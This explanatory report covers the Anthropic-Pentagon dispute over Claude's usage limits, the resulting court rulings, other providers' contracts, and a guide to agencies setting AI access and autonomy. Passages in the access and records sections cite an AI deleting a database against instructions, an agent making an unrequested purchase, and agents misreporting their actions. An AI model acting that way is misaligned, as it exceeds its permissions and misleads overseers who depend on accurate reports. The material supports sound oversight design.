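Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". To enforce it, Anthropic would first have to learn of a breach from an official, a contractor or a journalist. It could then go to court or refuse to supply the next model, but the Pentagon would still have the model it already had.

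When a model is moved to a classified network, its trained refusals hold up better than any other measure on the list. But a customer can ask for a version that refuses less, and a large customer is likely to get one.

### When anyone can download the model

Some providers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and retrain it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

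A licence can still forbid military use, but it is hard to enforce once others have copies of the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on a Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited this. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back.

| Provider's means | Model on the provider's servers | Model on a classified network | Model with public weights |
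|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply it | Works for each customer | Works until delivery | Lost on release |
| Training it to refuse | Works imperfectly | Works imperfectly, and the customer can ask for changes | Users can train the refusals away |
| Usage policy or contract | Provider can detect some breaches | Binding, but the provider depends on others to report a breach | Binding on paper, with little chance of detection |
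| Monitoring and blocking | Works | Lost, unless the customer shares results or control | Lost |
| Cutting off access | Works | Lost | Lost |
| Withholding newer models | Works | Works, but the old model keeps running | Works only for unreleased models |

### From the first contract to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then Anthropic had also received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process. Anthropic's two restrictions applied throughout, and the Pentagon did not identify any supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

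The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

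Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026, Amodei and a colleague met Hegseth, who called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He nonetheless gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

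Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under that rule, a caterer that supplied an army base could not also have supplied Anthropic's offices.

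On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that this was hard because staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost in the meantime. The department's dependence on Claude therefore gave Anthropic some leverage, even though the company could not switch Claude off.

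### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon holds that officials who answer to the public, not a vendor, should decide how the military acts within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

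The practical argument is at least as strong. Suppose analysts are searching a foreign network's communications during a crisis, and thousands of Americans appear in the data. Whether this is "mass surveillance of Americans" depends on who defines the phrase. If the company's definition applies, officers have to predict how executives who know little about the operation would interpret their own policy, and five suppliers might have five different definitions.

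Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Built In reports that the Pentagon was unwilling to accept case-by-case approval, which would be slow and could end in a refusal. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but a commander who heard about the question could reasonably wonder whether the company would object next time.

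Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that results when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

The case exaggerates Anthropic's power by calling it a "veto." The company couldn't see or stop the department's use of Claude, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to restrict operations beyond the usage policy. The department had also been working under that policy since it adopted Claude Gov.

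### The case for a maker's refusal

Anthropic's best argument was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. In a January email to Michael, Amodei said the proposed limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and denied second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations.

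This partly answers Rozenshtein's comparison with a company that sells the military an F-35 and then chooses the plane's missions. An aircraft maker also states how fast the plane can fly and how much it can carry, and nobody thinks this usurps the Pentagon's authority. A warning that a language model isn't fit to choose whom to kill is more like a load limit than a choice of missions. But customers can test a load limit, and if the Pentagon tested Claude in realistic conditions and found it reliable enough for a particular weapon, Anthropic's judgment would deserve less weight. Anthropic could still decline to sell.

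The ban on mass surveillance rests on different grounds. Anthropic gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it mainly argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This main argument is a judgment about what the law ought to prohibit, and a company has no special authority to make it. The best defence of the ban is Tillipman's point that under an "any lawful use" clause the government is often the only interpreter of what is lawful. Until a legislature or a court settles the question, a supplier that suspects a gap in the law can at least refuse to help exploit it.

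The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth told him there were many other vendors. Neither disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. They went to court over whether the government could do more than that to a supplier that had refused its terms. This may explain why Rozenshtein, who thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

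### The California case

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The case in the federal trial court in San Francisco concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about national security systems.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she called the disagreement over AI "an important public debate" but did not try to settle it. Her accompanying order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the government acted. Lin (2026) made explicit that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other providers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

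The final ruling in the trial court came on 27 August. Lin decided for Anthropic on nearly every claim:

- **Retaliation.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo itself listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown.
- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before imposing the measures, and showed no urgency that would justify this.
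- **Statutory power.** Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic did not fit the definition. The section also gives the secretary no power to ban a company from other agencies or to make contractors boycott it.
- **Reasoning and procedure.** The designation was arbitrary, and the government conceded procedural errors. Nothing in its record described what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, although the law requires a finding that none was reasonably available.

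Lin rejected a separate claim that the measures violated the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which would be odd if officials really feared sabotage.

MeriTalk reports that the ruling permanently blocks the § 3252 designation and leaves the department free to choose another vendor. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Parties to a civil case involving the federal government normally have 60 days to appeal, so the docket may show later action.

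### The Washington case

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, lets agencies exclude a supplier from their information technology and sends any challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military suppliers during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

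On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Section 4713 is worded more broadly than § 3252, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

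The majority also found no retaliation. To win on that claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Katsas accepted the first two points, but the majority concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to agree to a contract term, not its speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only after the talks collapsed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this passage of the opinion.

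Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not rule on the question of speech.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Measures under review | § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | § 4713 exclusion only |
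| Source of the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion lawful |
| Latest known position | Designation permanently blocked | Exclusion in force, with a request for rehearing undecided on 20 November |

The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, government lawyers told it that the two determinations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On retaliation, the majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic, but it explains less well why Hegseth also told every military contractor to stop dealing with the company. That ban, however, was at issue before Judge Lin, not the appeals court.

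The majority's evidence about Claude's performance looks weak compared with Lin's account of similar events. She treated the CDC's trouble as a commercial-model problem that Anthropic had helped to fix, and found no sign that the company had tried to stop any military use. However, the majority asked whether the department had enough support for its conclusion, which did not require the majority to agree with it.

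Critics worry that if trained refusals and a disagreement over terms are enough for exclusion, the Pentagon could use § 4713 against almost any AI company that turned down a clause. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary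 for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic’s case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

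### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a company should be able to restrict lawful military uses. They also did not have to define "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare", the two phrases at the centre of the negotiations. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it remains untested whether the government could use the Act to force a provider to supply a model without restrictions.

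It is also unclear how much trained refusals matter by themselves under § 4713, because the D.C. Circuit relied on them together with the dispute over terms and the confusion about a live operation. A provider that accepts every clause the Pentagon wants, but whose model declines to help design a nerve agent, would have a better case than Anthropic.

While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Pentagon can respond when a company refuses a term by barring its products from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for the department. That makes refusal much more expensive. Anthropic told the court that the cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse.

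### What other providers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...".

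These limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the weapons clause takes its restrictions from the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause may forbid little that the department hasn't already forbidden. The department can also rewrite the directive, though OpenAI said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The surveillance clause uses the word "intentionally", so it may not cover an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for someone else's.

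OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the model. It said the model would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared OpenAI staff involved. If that arrangement works as described, OpenAI keeps some of the monitoring that Anthropic lacked, which could be more useful than a strongly worded ban if the provider can't check compliance with it. In an internal message that leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic later published his apology for the message's tone, in which he also described the message as out of date.

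Less is public about the other companies' terms. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". By that account, the contract says Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

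| Provider | Reported scope of permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Who interprets the limits in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before March 2026 | Uses allowed by a special usage policy | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Disputed between provider and department |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Bars intentional domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Mostly the department, with some monitoring by OpenAI |
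| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | States that the system is not intended for either use without suitable oversight | The department |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | None reported | The department |

The Pentagon therefore got broadly the standard it wanted from three competitors of Anthropic, the only company that refused. Any real restriction on these uses now depends mainly on statutes, the department's own rules and the officials who apply them.

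### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

A provider can also limit how a model behaves, whatever the customer uses it for. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

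In a benefits office, an agent that lacked permission to open a medical record would have to report that it couldn't finish the case, rather than look for the same information through another account. A government would accept this kind of restriction much more easily than a ban on certain missions, because the provider would be reinforcing the deployer's own choices about access. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October, The Next Web reported. He said companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

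Military users may find the ranking less convenient. An operator who has lost contact with a drone can't tell it whether to continue, and a model that puts human control first might abandon a mission its commander wanted it to finish. The commander could argue that the launch order was itself an exercise of human control. Whether the model should accept that argument depends on who counts as authorised and how long their approval lasts, and the deployer would have to specify both in advance.

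When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then the code is a statement of intent, and there is no evidence yet that a model trained on it would give up a task when it should.

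## How a deploying agency buys a system and sets its access

Whatever the law and the provider's terms allow, an agency still has to decide what an AI system may do in its own offices. It should settle most of this before it signs a contract, because the contract can put some later choices out of reach. A benefits agency that is considering an AI assistant for disability claims, for example, would work through these steps in order:

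1. Define the task.
2. Classify the deployment context.
3. Ask whether the task needs AI at all.
4. List the affordances and strike out the unnecessary ones.
5. Cut the permissions to the minimum.
6. Choose a level of autonomy.
7. Name the people who may change these settings.
8. Set a review date.

### The task, the stakes and the alternative

An agency can't work out which databases a system needs from a task as vague as "Use AI to speed up claims", but it can from "Read the medical evidence in a new claim, list what is missing and draft a letter asking for it". Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, set out a planning method that starts with a charter recording the intended result, a measurable test of success, the people affected, the accountable owners and any prohibited uses. They have applied the method only to a fictional bank, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.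 Still, writing down the prohibited uses takes little effort. If the charter rules out deciding claims, an official who later wants the assistant to decide them has to ask someone to change the charter.

Agencies sometimes acquire an AI system without first identifying a task for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases at four federal agencies, describes a chatbot that GSA acquired with software for tracking building maintenance. GSA had no requirement for a chatbot, and the vendor offered it as an extra. Buying this way gets new features to staff quickly, but GAO warns that without contract terms on AI, the agency runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of a model that becomes less reliable over time.

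Officials classify the deployment context by what a malfunction could do. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if failures there would probably cause severe harm, and if complexity or a lack of time makes one failure likely to set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They chose these with loss of control over AI in mind, and did not include benefits offices. An agency should set a lower threshold for calling a context high-stakes, since one fault in a benefits system can cut off thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern.

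Their checklist also covers whether an affordance would turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one. An assistant that drafts letters is fairly harmless until someone connects it to the payment system, so officials have to revisit the classification after settling its access. They should also trace how other software would respond to a mistake. If the assistant wrongly marks a claim as withdrawn, the payment system might stop the money automatically. Stix and colleagues would reject AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

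The agency then compares the assistant with a credible alternative, which Cuneo and colleagues say could be ordinary automation or a service that people deliver. An online form that won't accept a claim without a medical report might solve much of the problem of missing evidence. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, only to find that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The VA retired the software for that reason in January 2023, before full use.

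### Cutting access to what the task needs

Stix and colleagues use the example of an email assistant to show how to cut an AI system's access. The proposed design gives the assistant access to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. The researchers question whether it needs the internet, because the user can supply whatever a reply needs, and whether it needs permission to delete emails, because archiving also clears the inbox and the user can undo it. They suggest narrowing the remaining access by letting the assistant see when the user is busy but not why, attach files only from a folder that the user fills, and read only the current email thread so that it can't leak the others.

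For the claims assistant, the same exercise might give these results:

| Proposed access | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim files | Keep, but read-only and one claim at a time | The task needs the evidence for one person |
| Outgoing mail | Allow drafts, not sending | A caseworker can read the letter and send it |
| Payment database | Strike | Spotting a missing report requires no payment data |
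| Internet | Strike | The agency can supply a current copy of its rules and forms |
| Running its own code | Strike | The task doesn't need it, and staff could not see what the code was doing |
| Deleting duplicate documents | Replace with hiding them | Staff can restore a hidden document |

The guiding rule is the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, under which each user or program gets only the permissions its work requires. Telling a model not to do something is a poor substitute for limiting its permissions. Stix and colleagues cite an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Cuneo and colleagues recommend enforcing important prohibitions outside the model where feasible. In the benefits office, the payment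 database should reject any change that comes from the assistant's account. The assistant therefore needs its own account, because if it logs in as a caseworker it can do everything the caseworker can.

Staff also need evidence that each control works. Cuneo and colleagues propose that staff record each control as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. An access filter that the agency owns but has never tried on this assistant is "not yet demonstrated".

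Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may eventually find ways around these limits. The limits also already make a system less useful. In the benefits office, an assistant without payment data can't detect that a claimant already receives a related benefit. The agency could solve this without connecting the database by using another program that checks for the related benefit and returns only a yes or no.

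### How much the system may do alone

An agency also has to choose how often the system involves a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column applies these levels to the benefits office.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs all the work, and the agent helps on request | A caseworker asks for a summary of one medical report |
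| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The assistant summarises the evidence while the caseworker checks dates, and both edit the same draft |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over directly | The assistant prepares the whole file and asks which condition matters most |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The assistant processes the claim and asks for consent before refusing it |
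| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The assistant decides claims and sends the letters |

Feng and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work, and level 4 for large numbers of minor decisions. Many agencies will want level 4 because a person still approves every important action. But it encourages people to approve requests without checking them, and the agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important. An agency can largely avoid the second problem by listing those actions itself and having its own software block them until a person approves.

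A system's capability does not determine its level. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if it has to consult the user before each action, and a program that can only do arithmetic may run unattended. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology company, base a procedure on this distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They rate what a system can do from C1, such as recognising patterns, to C5, running a whole operation, and rate what the organisation allows it to do on a separate scale from A1 to A5. The capability rating limits the permission level, and reviewers then look for a level below that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it.

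The most important step for a benefits agency is from A2, where the system only gives advice, to A3, where it acts under supervision. At A3, every action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other limit on the harm. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance but don't supervise each step, and some actions may be irreversible. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay between A1 and A3. They warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application, since a programmer can undo an AI agent's change to stored code but not a command that has already altered a chemical process.

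The procedure uses the company's existing questionnaires to determine whether a risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when the company would bear most of the losses, but a benefits agency also needs limits set from outside the agency, because claimants don't take part in its reviews.

The same number also means different things on the two scales. An agent at level 2 of the scheme by Feng and colleagues does some of the work itself, whereas a system at A2 only advises. A contract that specifies "level 2 autonomy" could mean either, so the agency should list the permitted actions instead.

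### Access tiers for the Brazilian armed forces

Armed forces could set default access by type of work. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), from Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, suggest four access tiers for the country's navy, army and air force. Their conceptual design is not official policy, and they have not yet tested it with a prototype.

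| Type of work | Data the agent could reach | What it could do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Search and combine data with the most freedom, and write reports | Every action that directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios | All decisions, which stay with generals and the defence ministry |
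| Operational | Command data for a theatre of operations | Connect information and propose courses of action | The operational commander's approval |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one unit or platform, possibly in real time | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | Direct control of any action that affects weapons |

The agent has the most freedom with the least sensitive data. Close to the fighting, it may receive the fastest data, but it can only alert and suggest. This is a sensible default, although the administrative tier may be too permissive. One ship's maintenance record may be harmless, but an agent that combines the records of a whole fleet could reveal which ships cannot sail.

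At the tactical tier, a person could formally control the weapon but have only seconds to consider an AI agent's suggestion. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve its suggestions. If operators approve everything within two seconds, the commander has good reason to doubt that they are exercising control.

### Ten thousand claims a month

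When an agency makes many similar decisions, choosing a system's level of autonomy partly means choosing how many of those decisions a person checks. In a hypothetical example, an agency's AI assistant proposes decisions on 10,000 claims a month, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer takes six minutes per claim and catches 70% of the errors.

Reviewing every claim takes 1,000 hours a month, the work of six or seven full-time staff, and the reviewers still miss 60 of the 200 errors. Reviewing a random sample of 5% takes 50 hours, but the sample contains only about ten errors. The reviewers catch seven of those, so 193 get through. Full review therefore catches 133 more errors and takes 950 more hours, or about 7.1 hours per extra error. Sampling is the better choice only if catching an error is worth less staff time than that.

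The threshold would be the same for a sample of any size, because reviewers always spend about seven hours for each error they catch:

$$\frac{0.1 \text{ hours per claim}}{0.02 \times 0.7} \approx 7.1 \text{ hours per error caught}$$

The cheapest option is to review no claims if errors cost less than that, and every claim if they cost more. A small sample is mainly useful as a rough warning that the error rate has changed. If reviewers find an average of seven errors a month, chance alone could produce a monthly count anywhere from about 2 to 13. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% could easily go unnoticed for months, though a rise to 6% would probably show up at once.

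The time an agency spends fixing a missed error depends on the system's permissions. Suppose every error is a decision to stop paying someone who is entitled to the money. If the assistant can stop a payment immediately, the agency might spend 20 hours on appeals, complaints and back payments for each missed error. The agency could instead allow only reversible actions. The assistant could propose to stop a payment, but the money would continue for 30 days, and a caseworker could cancel the proposal if the claimant objected. Correcting an error might then take three hours.

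| | Review every claim | Review 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 1,000 | 50 |
| Missed errors | 60 | 193 |
| Total hours if a missed error costs 20 | 2,200 | 3,910 |
| Total hours if a missed error costs 3 | 1,180 | 629 |

Full review is cheaper when stops are immediate, but sampling is cheaper by almost half when they are reversible, even though the model makes the same number of mistakes in both cases.

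But an error is reversible only if someone notices it in time. If a claimant doesn't object within the 30 days, the payment stops and the error takes up 20 hours. Sampling therefore takes less time than reviewing every claim only if at least three quarters of the missed errors come to light before the deadline. If only half do, a missed error takes up 11.5 hours on average, and the agency should go back to reviewing every claim. People who are seriously ill or have trouble with official letters are probably the least likely to object, so an agency should run a trial to measure the share of missed errors that come to light in time before relying on it.

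In practice, some errors wrongly cut payments and others wrongly allow them, so an agency can review the two kinds of decision at different rates. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions would stop or reduce a payment, and 2% of each group are wrong. A caseworker reviews all 2,000 and a 5% sample of the rest. This takes 240 hours and misses 12 wrongful cuts, the same number as full review, which takes 1,000 hours. However, it misses about 154 mistaken payments instead of 48. The agency can reverse those later, but doing so may hurt claimants if it demands back money they have already spent.

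The calculation favors sampling by counting only the cost of staff time. At $50 an hour, roughly seven hours cost about $360, and a claimant who wrongly loses a month's benefit could easily lose more than that. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch 70% of errors however many claims they read, which is optimistic.

### Who may change the settings, and when

Each of these settings needs a named owner. The manager of the claims programme answers for the backlog and will usually want more access, so someone else should approve it, preferably a security or privacy official. Reducing access should be easier than expanding it, and any supervisor who sees something wrong should be able to make the assistant read-only.

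The assistant may be able to ask for more access. Stix and colleagues note that these requests can make a system more useful, but also less safe if users accept them without considering the implications. A caseworker with forty claims waiting has a strong incentive to click "allow", so the agency should send these requests to whoever is responsible for the access setting.

A review date guards against slow changes that nobody would think to report. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one or the data become more confidential. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

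An agency can apply the same idea to its own approvals by making the review date an expiry date. If nobody completes the review, the assistant loses its permission to act and goes back to giving advice. The agency then has to keep enough trained staff to handle the claims without the assistant. This is expensive, but it also protects claimants if the vendor fails.

### Contract terms that fix later choices

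An agency can adjust only the parts of an AI system that its contract lets it see and change. GAO's April 2026 report, GAO-26-107859, examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and the VA. The purchases included Maven and a VA system that helps assess benefit claims. The sample can't represent the whole government, but it shows what happened when particular terms were missing.

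The contract first has to state what the system should achieve. The Pentagon originally funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance requirements before awarding further contracts. The officials responsible for the VA's claims system had trouble setting criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts.

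**Independent testing.** Testing terms like those in M-25-22 can be hard to add to an existing contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. That contract limited the terms FEMA could add, so FEMA could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Testing is hard even when an agency has the right to do it, because well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet, according to NIST officials interviewed by GAO. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts.

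**Notice of updates.** The agency approves its settings for one version of the model, so its tests may no longer apply if the vendor replaces that version. OMB's M-25-22 only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features, so a careful agency will write that requirement into the contract, along with the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Testing can also save money. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, and its staff test new versions partly to see whether they justify their often much higher prices.

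**Data rights.** FEMA also bought software that assessed storm damage from aerial images. The agency could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states because it had not secured the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. Maven's officials met for two days with lawyers and contracting staff to discuss data rights, but still felt they needed more training.

**Export of records.** A claimant may appeal long after the contract has ended, so the agency needs records it can read without the vendor's software. Cuneo and colleagues propose keeping the agent's own account of an action separate from the authoritative record of what the system did, and recording attempted actions as well as completed ones. The agent's account isn't sufficient proof because it may report sending a letter that never went out.

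An agency needs a workable way to stop using a vendor's system, partly so that it can refuse a high price. One vendor's proposal for targeting software in the Army's new combat vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army could reject the offer because it did not yet depend on the product. An agency that has connected one vendor's model to every claims office would find it much harder to refuse such a price. The right to leave also has to work in practice, as the Pentagon found when it gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. An agency can test this by switching one office to another model, or to manual work, for a week.

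The best argument against long contracts is that they delay purchases. Senior VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the ordinary rules can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. Standard clauses could shorten the process, and officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they would welcome vetted terms. But none of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from earlier purchases. FEMA staff, for example, noticed that the damage software had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart and gave the vendor input about it, but did not document that input. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, though it had retired the software by February 2026. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting these lessons systematically, and they agreed.

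### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon moved much faster with GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon announced the platform in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the number of users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million a day by June. In September, Graham (2026) reported over 2 million weekly users in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

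Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as part of a push to bring AI deeper into everyday military work. ChatGPT was added only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

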